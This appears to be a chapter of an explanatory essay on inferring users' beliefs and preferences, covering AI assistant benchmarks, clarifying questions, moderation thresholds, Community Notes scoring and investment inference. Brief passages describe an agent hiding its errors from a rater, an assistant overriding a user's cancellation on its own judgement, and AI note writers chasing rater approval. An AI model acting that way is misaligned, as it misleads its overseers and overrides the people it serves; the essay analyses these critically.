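A programmer gets an error because Python cannot find a package. She concludes that the package is missing and asks an assistant to install it again. But she has already installed it, in a different Python environment (a self-contained copy of Python with its own packages) from the one her program uses. If the assistant does as she asks, she will get the same error. The assistant should instead switch the program to the environment that has the package.

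*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 390 situations like this, covering software, education, culture and personal preferences. In one, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water because she thinks it works like a stock cube. The AI model is given what the user saw and asked for, but not what is actually true. A second AI model then uses checklists to score three things: whether the first model identified the user's belief, whether it understood her background, and whether its solution dealt with the real problem. The table gives the solution scores out of 100, averaged over the four subjects.

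| Model | Asked only to help | Asked to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them | The same, after ten turns of earlier interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 5 | 11 | 28 |

All six models did better on average when asked to think about the user's beliefs. More reasoning alone does not explain the gain, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26 when Ruan and colleagues told it to think step by step but did not mention beliefs. Giving models the user's actual belief also generally improved their solutions, while giving them another user's belief made the solutions worse on average.

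The low scores in the first column probably exaggerate the problem. Nobody could be sure from the error message alone that the programmer was using the wrong environment, and a real coding agent could check. Also, every user in BASIS is mistaken, so the scores don't penalise a model that would also doubt users who are right.

Ruan and colleagues also had software engineers examine 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 47 of them, the programmer's instructions were incomplete, incorrect or both, and following them literally would not have finished the job. The agents followed them literally anyway in 22 of the 47. In another 16 they asked for clarification but accepted the user's mistaken view of the problem, and in only 9 (19%) did they notice the flaw in the instructions and act on it. The sample included only conversations of more than eight turns, which may overstate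 how often instructions are flawed, because an agent can complete a good request in two turns.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested agents on users who were right as well as users who were wrong. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. Across 16 tasks of this kind, 27 older agents went ahead 95% of the time when the user's claim was true and 28% of the time when it was false. When the user made no claim, they went ahead 83% and 67% of the time in the same two situations. This pattern is sensible, because a user who states her belief makes her goal much clearer. Someone who just says "delete the folder" may want the contents gone too, but someone who thinks it is empty probably doesn't mean to delete a file.

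The same agents were less careful when the claim concerned something they had not yet looked at. In another task, a user wants to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the search shows one reservation but reports that two match. In tasks like this, 18 of the older agents acted on the record shown 65% of the time, and 78% of the time if the user had said there was only one. The newest models in the study (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always opened the second record and then never acted. They also never acted on a false claim that something was empty. But an agent can correct a user's false belief only if it has better information than the user, and when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, these models went ahead in at least 93% of runs.

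### When a question is worth asking

Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent look something up if it can, and ask the user if it can't. Asking too often is annoying, however, and there is a standard way to decide when a question is worthwhile. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define the value of a question as

(expected value of the best action after hearing the answer) − (expected value of the best action now)

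and have the assistant ask only if this exceeds the cost of the user's time and effort.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that the user doesn't need the file it found in the folder. If she doesn't need it, deleting the folder is worth 1 to her and leaving it alone is worth 0. If she does need it, deleting the folder is worth −50 if the deletion is permanent and −1 if she can restore the file from a backup.

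| | Deletion is permanent | She can restore the file |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then delete only if she doesn't need the file | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of the question | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If answering counts as a loss of 0.2 to her, the assistant should ask when deletion is permanent, and otherwise delete the folder and tell her about the file. If it instead asked whenever it was less than, say, 80% sure of her wishes, it would treat the two cases alike. Asking why she was tidying up might teach the assistant a lot about her, but the answer would be worth nothing here unless it changed what happened to the folder.

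Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities by listing what the user might want, giving each possibility a probability and simulating the user's answers. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand.

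*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users, the method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering task, it asked less when users could easily correct a bad answer. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort went up, apparently because they used the extra effort to improve an answer to the wrong question. The users in these tests were mostly simulated, and the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question themselves.

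For someone supervising several agents, that cost also depends on what else is waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each agent can search for the missing information, ask for it, or work on other parts of its task. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, since it can do that work while it waits for the answer. A policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules.

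People find it hard to describe their preferences, so an assistant may do better to offer them a choice. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that has learned from demonstrations to carry coffee past a laptop. Its teacher paid little attention to how close the mug came to people, so the robot asks her to choose between two movements that differ in that distance and tells her what to look at. In a study with 12 people, choosing the questions this way improved the reward that the robot learned, and so did explaining them. Some participants disliked concentrating on one feature, because they wanted to weigh it against the others.

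All these calculations assume that the user can answer correctly. If the assistant asks the programmer whether she is sure the package is missing, she will say yes because she believes it is. She would give the same answer if she were wrong, so it has no value. The assistant should check the environment itself, or ask about something she knows, such as how she started the program. It could also ask how likely she thinks each explanation is, although laboratory experiments have shown how unreliable such reports can be.

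### Whose beliefs the assistant should use

An assistant that has worked out what a person wants and believes may think that some of her beliefs are false. It can then pursue her goals using its own beliefs, or act as she would approve given hers. For example, an assistant playing poker for Alice, who wants money, might be 90% sure that Bob is bluffing when she thinks he has the better hand. It would call if it used its own beliefs and fold if it used hers. An automated investment adviser faces the same choice when a client is too pessimistic about shares.

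Abram Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, argues for the second approach. He proposes that the assistant choose the action with the highest expected value, estimated from the person's own values and probabilities.

Demski points out an advantage of the second approach: the assistant doesn't have to separate beliefs from goals, which was impossible from choices alone in the poker example. Similarly, a homeowner who gives a flood a 1% chance and puts the damage at $100,000 should spend the same on preventing it as one who gives it a 10% chance and puts the damage at $10,000. Under the second approach, the assistant needs only the product of probability and damage, which is $1,000 for both. It also folds for Alice whichever explanation of her own fold is correct, while under the first approach it has to know which.

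Demski's other argument concerns serious disagreements, such as when an AI system thinks a plan will do a great deal of good, people think it will be a disaster, and there is no time to find out who is right. A system that pursues human goals using its own beliefs will carry out the plan, while one that acts in ways people would approve of will not.

Human beliefs are often wrong, though, so an assistant that relies on them may preserve people's errors. Demski answers that the person would need to approve of the assistant's general policy, not of each action. A person may trust a weather forecast or a planning program more than her own judgement, and would then want the assistant to use it. Our programmer would probably approve of an assistant that checks the environment before installing anything, even if she thinks the check is unnecessary today.

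This reply works only when she trusts the right things. A commenter on the post imagines an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how. The commenter says it should surely buy the ticket, even if its owner would object. Demski replies that if the owner has reason to think the AI is unreliable about lotteries, she has no reason to want it to act on such beliefs. That is a good reason not to build an AI that buys tickets whenever it is confident, but if this one does know the numbers, she still loses the prize. Demski also concedes that people may easily be wrong about which programs to trust. If the AI can explain itself, she may change her mind, but a persuasive enough AI could then get her approval for almost anything.

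Approving of a policy is also different from approving of its results. The rater in the CUDA example gave high scores to logs from an agent that hid its errors, because she didn't know it had hidden them. If someone had asked her beforehand whether the agent should hide errors, she would have said no. Training on her scores is therefore not what Demski proposes.

The first approach has the opposite weakness of inviting paternalism. Demski notes that a system confident in its plan can always resist people it considers irrational. Suppose a woman tells her assistant to cancel a trip and mentions a storm. The assistant knows the storm will miss her route, concludes that she would want to go if she knew this, and keeps the booking. But she may never have wanted to go, and the storm may have been an excuse. If she complains, the assistant can attribute her complaint to her false belief about the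 storm. An assistant that is free to explain any instruction as a mistake has no reliable way to discover that it has misunderstood the user's goal.

Another commenter suggests a compromise in which the AI uses its own beliefs but asks the person when the result would differ too much from what she would approve. This seems right for most present-day assistants. The woman with the storm needs only one sentence of explanation before she decides, and the programmer might not mind if the assistant changed the environment first and told her afterwards, since she can easily undo it. The compromise does not help in Demski's example, where there is no time to ask. In that case, the argument for respecting people's beliefs is strongest if the plan is irreversible, because people could never undo a mistaken plan but could usually still adopt a good one later.

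## Content moderation: labels, shares and removals

Maya and Tom moderate posts for a social media company, and both remove the same post under a rule against threats. Maya is 90% sure the post is a threat, and she removes posts only when she is at least 80% sure. Tom is only 40% sure, but he removes anything he thinks is more than 30% likely to be a threat. The formula for decision thresholds implies that Maya considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as leaving up a threat, while Tom considers leaving up a threat about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

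The company's records show only that both of them removed the post. A system trained on those records will learn to remove similar posts, but it can't learn from them that Maya and Tom disagree about the facts and about which error is worse. Suppose they then read the whole conversation around the post, and each puts the chance of a threat at 50%. Maya restores the post and Tom doesn't, and no one could have predicted this from the records.

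Longer records of moderators' decisions may not reveal what they believe. Suppose Maya thinks a post is 80% likely to be a threat whenever Tom thinks it is 30% likely, and their odds always differ by the same factor. They will still make the same decision about every post if the odds Maya requires before removing one are higher than Tom's by that factor. A researcher can compare a doctor's decisions with what later happened to her patients, but usually no later event settles whether a post was a threat or a joke.

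### Asking about facts and asking about rules

A company might try to avoid this problem by asking people only about facts. If a rule forbids obscene language, paid workers can mark the comments that contain it, a model can learn from their labels, and software can then apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people whether a comment breaks the rule.

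The researchers wrote four simple rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Each rule had its own set of 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 workers from each group labeled each item. Workers in the factual group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. If a worker said yes to any of the three, the researchers counted it as a violation. Workers in the rule group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and picked the features that justified their answer.

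The factual group's answers produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 38% of the individual meals, and on 63% of the meals about which members of the factual group disagreed. The gap remained when the researchers told another group the purpose of the labels, for example that the clothes were for an office or school.

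Some of the gap could arise because a worker who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. If each answer had a 10% chance of being a mistaken yes, 27% of harmless items would count as violations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rule group was also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 individual features.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people may weigh their errors differently in the two tasks. Suppose a worker is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. If she is only describing a photograph, the two errors are equally bad, so she says yes. If her answer means that the owner has broken the building's rules, she may want to be 70% sure, so she says no, even though her belief is the same. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because nobody asked the workers for probabilities. The researchers also say that judging a violation may be a different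 mental task from judging a fact.

The gap also appeared in models trained on the labels. Models trained on the factual labels found more violations than people who judged the rule directly. Training on the factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20–40% random errors to the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For the forum comments, using the rule group's labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from training a larger model on the factual labels.

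These figures depend on taking the rule group's answers as correct. A company that wants its rule applied literally might prefer the stricter factual labels, and Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which approach is right. Even a factual yes-or-no label depends on how sure the worker wanted to be before saying yes, so it doesn't directly record her belief.

### What people believe and what they share

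Platforms have far more data on what users share than on what moderators decide, but experiments suggest that people often share news stories without believing them.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, review experiments in which some people rated the accuracy of headlines and others said whether they would share the same headlines. The truth of a headline affected accuracy ratings far more than whether it suited the rater's politics, but it usually had little effect on sharing decisions, where politics mattered more. People were willing to share more of the false headlines than the raters judged accurate. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, Pennycook, Rand and others attributed only about 16% of the sharing of false headlines to people who knew the headlines were false.

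Their explanation is that people often don't think about accuracy when they share. In their model, the value of sharing a post is the sum, over its features, of

(attention to the feature) × (how much the person cares about it) × (how strongly the post has it)

where attention is either 0 or 1, and a person can attend to only a few features at a time. Suppose a headline is false, which counts as −3 for a particular woman, but it also flatters her party (+2) and is funny (+1). If she can attend to two features and notices the politics and the joke, sharing is worth 3 and she shares it. If she notices the politics and the falsehood, it is worth −1 and she doesn't. Neither her preferences nor her ability to recognise the falsehood has changed. A learner that assumes she considered everything would conclude that she believes the headline or doesn't mind spreading falsehoods.

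To test the explanation, the researchers drew people's attention to accuracy, often by asking them to rate one unrelated headline before they started. Across 20 experiments with 26,863 Americans, such prompts increased the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines by 72%. A gap of 5 percentage points, for example, would grow to 8.6. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* describes an experiment with headlines about COVID-19 in which a prompt nearly tripled the gap.

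Several details support the attention model. Asking people how funny a headline was had no such effect. The accuracy prompts reduced sharing most for the least plausible headlines, and they didn't change how important people said it was to share only accurate news. A similar message also improved the quality of the news sources that Twitter users shared over the next 24 hours. But nobody knows how long the effect lasts, and the surveys may have missed the small number of users who spread the most misinformation.

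Sharing carries some information about belief. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, Chinese readers were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had failed to recognise that it was false. The researchers asked readers to judge each claim before asking whether they would share it, which may have made them think about accuracy and so strengthened the link between belief and sharing.

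### What clicks and replies say about preferences

Platforms use sharing and many other user actions to choose what to show people. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would share a post, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it. Such a system treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see the post.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking of posts with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each: the ten that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users saw all the posts in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to be shown posts like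 it.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the recent posts (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political posts lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and users felt worse about that side after reading them. In Twitter's internal experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

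The researchers then simulated a third feed from the ten posts, out of about 20, that each user rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it removed posts from the other side and posts hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome, but a pool of 20 is too small to test this. Asking people what they want to see therefore produces a different feed from watching what they do, but it doesn't necessarily leave them better informed.

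Replies are especially hard to interpret, because people may reply to agree with a post or to correct one they think is false. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition and caring, and compared their answers with the values expressed in the posts on their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (on a scale from −1 to 1). But the values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

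Replies may be part of the reason. The values expressed in posts that users liked or reposted correlated with the users' own values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was close to zero, at about 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user keeps arguing with posts she dislikes, X may therefore show her more of them. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this directly, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

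*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study whether users can correct the algorithm themselves by refusing to engage with what they don't really want. In the model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part decides for how long. Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She listens for 30 minutes on average when the app starts with the singer and for 10 minutes when it starts with calm music. An app that maximises listening time will choose the singer unless she turns the singer down more than two-thirds of the time.

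Each refusal costs her something now and helps her only later, so it is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. If enough other listeners do prefer the singer, she has to plan for more than

(value of calm music) / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

interactions. With values of 10 and 8, that is five interactions. With values of 10 and 9.5, it is 20. Someone who plans less far ahead will accept the singer every time, and the app will have no sign that she wanted anything else.

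Shirali shows that even a slightly tiresome button for expressing disinterest can help, because it lets the user report her preference without giving up the music. If pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.5, the horizon in the first case falls from five interactions to about 3.9.

Under the model's assumptions, she knows what she wants and how the app will respond. If she wrongly thinks the app ignores refusals, she has no reason to refuse, and her listening will look like that of someone who prefers the singer. Her engagement then depends on her beliefs about the algorithm as well as her taste in music.

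### How Community Notes scores a note

Some platforms also ask users to judge corrections to other people's posts. On X, volunteers write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta adopted X's algorithm in 2025. According to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a note on Meta's version reaches consensus when people who previously disagreed about other notes rate it helpful.

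Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original method, which took its title from the system's earlier name. It gives a rating of helpful the value 1 and not helpful the value 0 (somewhat helpful later became 0.5), and predicts each rating as

baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm is given no information about anyone's politics. It starts with a mostly empty table of ratings and looks for the numbers that best reproduce the ratings in it. It assigns similar viewpoints to raters who like the same notes and opposite viewpoints to raters who like different ones. If people on one side like a note and people on the other side don't, the last term can explain the difference. The note's helpfulness is what remains after allowing for viewpoints and generosity.

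Suppose that 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, and that the baseline and generosity add up to 0.2 for everyone.

| Note | Helpful ratings among the 90 | Helpful ratings among the 10 | Helpful ratings overall | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

Note A would win a simple vote because its supporters outnumber its opponents. But X requires a helpfulness of at least 0.40, so only note B qualifies.

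The algorithm also penalises large numbers, so that it doesn't read too much into a few ratings. The penalty is five times as heavy for helpfulness, generosity and the baseline as for viewpoints, which means that the algorithm explains as much as it can by viewpoint first. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine neutral ratings to every note. The score is then roughly

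(unpenalised helpfulness) × k / (k + 9)

for a note with k ratings. Note B would have a score of 0.26 after 10 ratings and would need 36 to reach 0.40.

After the first calculation, the original method removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time and people who had written too many unhelpful notes. It then repeated the calculation with the remaining raters. X has since added requirements, including a limit of 0.5 on the absolute value of a note's viewpoint score, and now recalculates the scores every hour.

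In the tests by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw notes chosen in this way were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone, and 25–34% less likely to like or repost it. Republicans in particular found these notes more helpful than notes chosen by a large majority vote.

The main drawback is that most notes never appear. According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. He examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every other requirement of the main scoring model. About a third would have qualified if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. His alternative publishes a note when the evidence from its ratings is at least as strong as that for several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, this added almost 36,000 notes, and raters drawn from the wider population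 graded them about as highly as the notes that only X's system had published.

### Whether raters share beliefs or values

A rater may call a note unhelpful because she thinks it is false, or because she thinks it is true but petty, irrelevant or unfair. The ratings don't distinguish these reasons. Suppose one note cites a study of vaccines, and raters on one side doubt the study. Another note points out that a politician's joke was inaccurate. Everyone agrees that it was, but raters on the politician's side don't think a joke needs correcting. If the same people give both notes the same ratings, the algorithm gives the notes the same helpfulness and viewpoint scores. Better evidence might bring the raters together on the first note but not on the second, because they already agree that the joke was inaccurate.

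Agreement is also ambiguous, because raters on both sides may approve of a note either because it is true or because they share a mistaken belief. Laprevotte cites one encouraging result on accuracy, that medical professionals judged 98% of the notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But not every note is about accuracy. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed notes from the 2026 US midterms, the first national elections since Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, and reported that amateurs behave differently from professional fact-checkers.

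Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found that one viewpoint per rater isn't enough to describe the disagreements on X. They refitted the model to 213 million ratings, giving each rater and each note two viewpoints instead of one. On ratings the model had not seen, the typical prediction error was 0.377 with no viewpoints, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third hardly reduced it further.

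The main division among raters looks like left against right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second division as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest along it. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 72% of those that divided raters least on the second division, compared with 12% of those that divided them most.

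If the interpretation is right, many of these disagreements are about whom to believe. Two raters may both want accurate posts about vaccines but rate a note differently because only one of them trusts the agency it cites. However, the researchers inferred the scale's meaning from the topics of the notes and didn't ask raters whom they trust. The ratings alone can't show whether the interpretation is right, because rotating the two scales together gives different viewpoints but the same predictions. Researchers have to choose a rotation, and no choice guarantees that one scale measures beliefs and the other values.

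The platforms ask raters why they found a note unhelpful. Those answers could help if they separated "this is false" from "this isn't needed", although people may call a note false because they dislike it. The rule that removes raters who often disagree with the results also gives a rater who wants to keep her influence a reason to rate a note as she expects others to. Her rating may then reflect her beliefs about the other raters more than her opinion of the note.

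### Language models as writers and moderators

X has allowed AI systems to write Community Notes since July 2025. The *AI Community Notes tracker* from Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, lists a report that eight AI bots write half of the notes. The researcher Renée DiResta built her own AI note writer for the midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she writes that X itself runs the six bots that dominate the system.

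Human raters still decide which notes appear. According to fg-zettelkasten's *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (2026), a summary of a paper by X's team, AI writers must first pass automated checks, including one for harassment. The number of notes they may then submit depends on how often raters approve of their work. X's team considers the main limit on the system to be the time people are willing to spend rating notes, and concludes that AI writers supplement the work of human writers.

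Like RLHF, this arrangement rewards an AI writer for approval from people who may not have checked the facts. The writer could earn that approval by being accurate, but also by choosing topics on which raters already agree. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 27% of notes about scams and fraud, 9% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines, and 7% of those about immigration. An AI writer could therefore get a larger allowance by writing about scams such as cryptocurrency giveaways. Those notes would still be useful, but the most disputed claims would be left to other writers.

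Language models can also moderate content by reading a rule and judging whether a post breaks it. Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 label the same posts that their participants had judged for anger, partisanship and hostility, and the overall findings were similar. This supports using the model's labels to estimate averages, but it doesn't show that the model and the participants would agree about a borderline post.

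How a company trains such a model affects what its output means. If the model is trained to predict removals, its output is the share of moderators who would remove a post, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the post breaks the rule. Suppose half of the company's moderators have Maya's threshold of 80%, half have Tom's threshold of 30%, and they all agree about how likely each post is to be a threat. Moderators with Tom's threshold remove every post between 30% and 80%, and those with Maya's leave them all up. The model will therefore output 50% both for a post that is 35% likely to be a threat and for one that is 75% likely.

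A company could instead ask a language model how likely a post is to be a threat and apply its own threshold to the answer. It could then change the threshold without retraining the model, as the hospital can when its program reports probabilities for X-rays. It would have to check the probabilities first, because in the medical tests by Yamin and colleagues, language models' decisions contained information that their reported probabilities left out. The company would have no outcomes to check them against, so it would probably have to use the verdicts of a panel of experienced moderators, which also depend on how the panel weighs the two kinds of error.

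### What moderators' probabilities would cost and add

If Maya and Tom had each recorded a probability with their decision, the company would have known that they disagreed about the post. It could have shown them the rest of the conversation, or explained what the rule means by a threat. With more such records, it could estimate their thresholds and, if those differed, decide which to use and tell them both. Without these records, it might respond to inconsistent removals by training moderators further to recognise threats, which would not resolve a disagreement over how cautious to be.

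Laidlaw and Russell's formula implies that 74 decisions are enough to locate a moderator's threshold to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she takes ten seconds to report each probability, the extra work takes about 12 minutes. Most posts are clearly acceptable or clearly not, so borderline cases will be rarer than this assumes. If they are a tenth as common, the extra work would take about two hours. The company would need to repeat the exercise for each rule, since a moderator may be more cautious about removing political speech than about removing spam. These figures also assume that she reports her beliefs accurately and applies the same threshold every time.

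Accuracy is harder to obtain. A company could use a proper scoring rule to pay moderators for predicting what an expert panel would decide, but the moderators would then report their beliefs about the panel rather than about the post itself. A moderator who knew that the panel removed anything doubtful would give a high probability of removal to a post she considered harmless.

As with doctors, asking people for a probability before they decide can change the decision, and asking afterwards encourages them to justify it. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a study in which jurors were less likely to convict a defendant if they first estimated the probability that he had committed the crime. They also cite experiments in which, as people moved towards a verdict, they came to see ambiguous evidence as supporting it.

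The company could avoid both effects by having some moderators make decisions and others, who have no decision to justify, give probabilities for the same posts. It would have to pay two people to read each post in the sample, and assume that the two groups hold roughly the same beliefs. That assumption would have been false for Maya and Tom. If the company had used Tom's probability of 40% to interpret Maya's removal, it would have concluded that her threshold was below 40%, when it was 80%.

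## Financial markets: portfolios, surveys and prices

An investor's account shows to the dollar how much she has put into each asset, which is more detail than the yes or no a moderator records for each post. Financial firms have millions of such accounts, and decades of prices from which to estimate what an investor could reasonably have expected. But an account does not show whether someone holds few stocks because she dislikes risk or because she expects stocks to do badly.

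### Two investors with the same portfolio

In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how much of her savings an investor should hold in stocks when she can also earn a safe rate of interest. In the simplest case, the answer is

share in stocks = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is the yearly return she expects from stocks minus the safe rate. Risk aversion measures how strongly she dislikes uncertainty about her wealth. The variance is the square of the volatility, which measures how much returns differ from year to year. With a volatility of 20%, roughly the historical figure for the stock market, the variance is 0.04.

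Two invented investors, Ruth and Clara, each hold half their savings in stocks. Ruth expects an excess return of 6% and has a risk aversion of 3, so her share is 0.06 / (3 × 0.04) = 50%. Clara expects only 3% but has a risk aversion of 1.5, so her share is also 0.03 / (1.5 × 0.04) = 50%.

An automated adviser now takes over both accounts. It forecasts an excess return of 6% and assumes its clients expect the same, so it infers a risk aversion of 3 for both women and leaves their portfolios alone. This is right for Ruth, but if the forecast is correct and the adviser persuaded Clara of it, she would want 0.06 / (1.5 × 0.04) = 100% of her savings in stocks.

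To see what the mistake costs her, we can convert each portfolio into the guaranteed return above the safe rate that she would accept in exchange for it:

share × expected excess return − ½ × risk aversion × variance × share²

| If the excess return is 6% | Ruth | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holding half in stocks | 1.5% | 2.25% |
| Value of holding everything in stocks | 0% | 3% |

Clara loses 0.75 percentage points a year, or $1,500 on savings of $200,000. The opposite mistake would be worse. If the adviser forecast 6% but assumed that its clients expected 3%, it would infer a risk aversion of 1.5 for both and move Ruth entirely into stocks. She would lose 1.5 percentage points a year, leaving her no better off than if she owned no stocks.

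The variance in the formula is also a belief. A third investor might expect 6% and have Clara's risk aversion, but hold only half her savings in stocks because she thinks volatility is 28%.

### Assuming the beliefs or assuming the preference

Operations researchers call this kind of inference inverse optimisation, and it works much like inverse reinforcement learning. Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, applied it to investors who choose their holdings by minimising

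½ × (variance of the portfolio) − r × (expected return of the portfolio)

where r is the investor's risk tolerance, the inverse of her risk aversion. The program receives a series of portfolios and the market prices at the time of each. After each portfolio, it moves its estimate of r towards a value that would make the observed holdings nearly optimal, but not too far from the previous estimate, so it can follow a preference that changes over time. Yu and colleagues ran it on ten years of mutual funds' holdings. They also tested it on artificial portfolios with a known risk tolerance, which it recovered almost exactly.

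That test could not expose the problem with Clara, because the portfolios had been built with the same expected returns that the program used. In the formula, r multiplies the expected return, so an investor who expects half as much from every asset and has twice the risk tolerance makes identical choices. When there are many assets, an unusual mix may reveal that Clara's view of which will do best differs from the program's figures, but not that she is more pessimistic about all of them.

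Some investors also care which companies they own. In *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025) try to recover risk aversion together with the costs that investors attach to trading and to owning companies with poor environmental or social records. In their basic model, an investor's holdings depend on each asset's expected return minus its cost to her. An investor who expects an oil company to earn 5% but would give up 2 points to avoid owning it will, in this model, hold as many of its shares as one who has no objection to oil but expects the company to earn 3%. The researchers supply the expected returns themselves, so their method would record the second investor's pessimism as an environmental preference.

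*Robo-advising* (2019) describes an adviser that learns a client's risk aversion from the portfolios she picks. Each request takes up her time, so the adviser has to balance asking again against relying on an old estimate. The model allows her to make mistakes, but assumes that on average she acts on her true preference. Clara's choices don't fit this assumption, because her low forecast reduces her share of stocks every time. As the adviser observes more of her choices, its estimate that her risk aversion is 3 will become more certain.

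The Black–Litterman model, which Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed at Goldman Sachs in 1990, makes the opposite assumption. It takes risk aversion as given and works out expected returns. The starting point is the market portfolio, meaning all the assets that investors hold between them. The model asks what returns would make this portfolio the best choice. If assets move independently, the answer for each is

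expected excess return = risk aversion × variance × share of the market

If stocks make up 60% of the market, the variance of their returns is 0.04 and risk aversion is 2.5, stocks must have an expected excess return of 2.5 × 0.04 × 0.6 = 6%. A fund manager can then add her own forecast, which the model averages with this implied return, giving her forecast more weight the more confident she is.

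With a risk aversion of 5 instead of 2.5, the implied return on stocks would be 12%. This makes no difference if the manager has no forecast of her own, because the recommended share in stocks is still 60%. But suppose she forecasts 8% and averages this equally with the implied return. If the implied return is 6%, the average is 7% and the recommended share rises to 70%. If the implied return is 12%, the average is 10% and the recommended share falls to 50%. Whether her forecast counts as optimistic or pessimistic therefore depends on the assumed risk aversion. Yu and colleagues point out that most methods of this kind treat this preference as known.

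### What investors expect and what they hold

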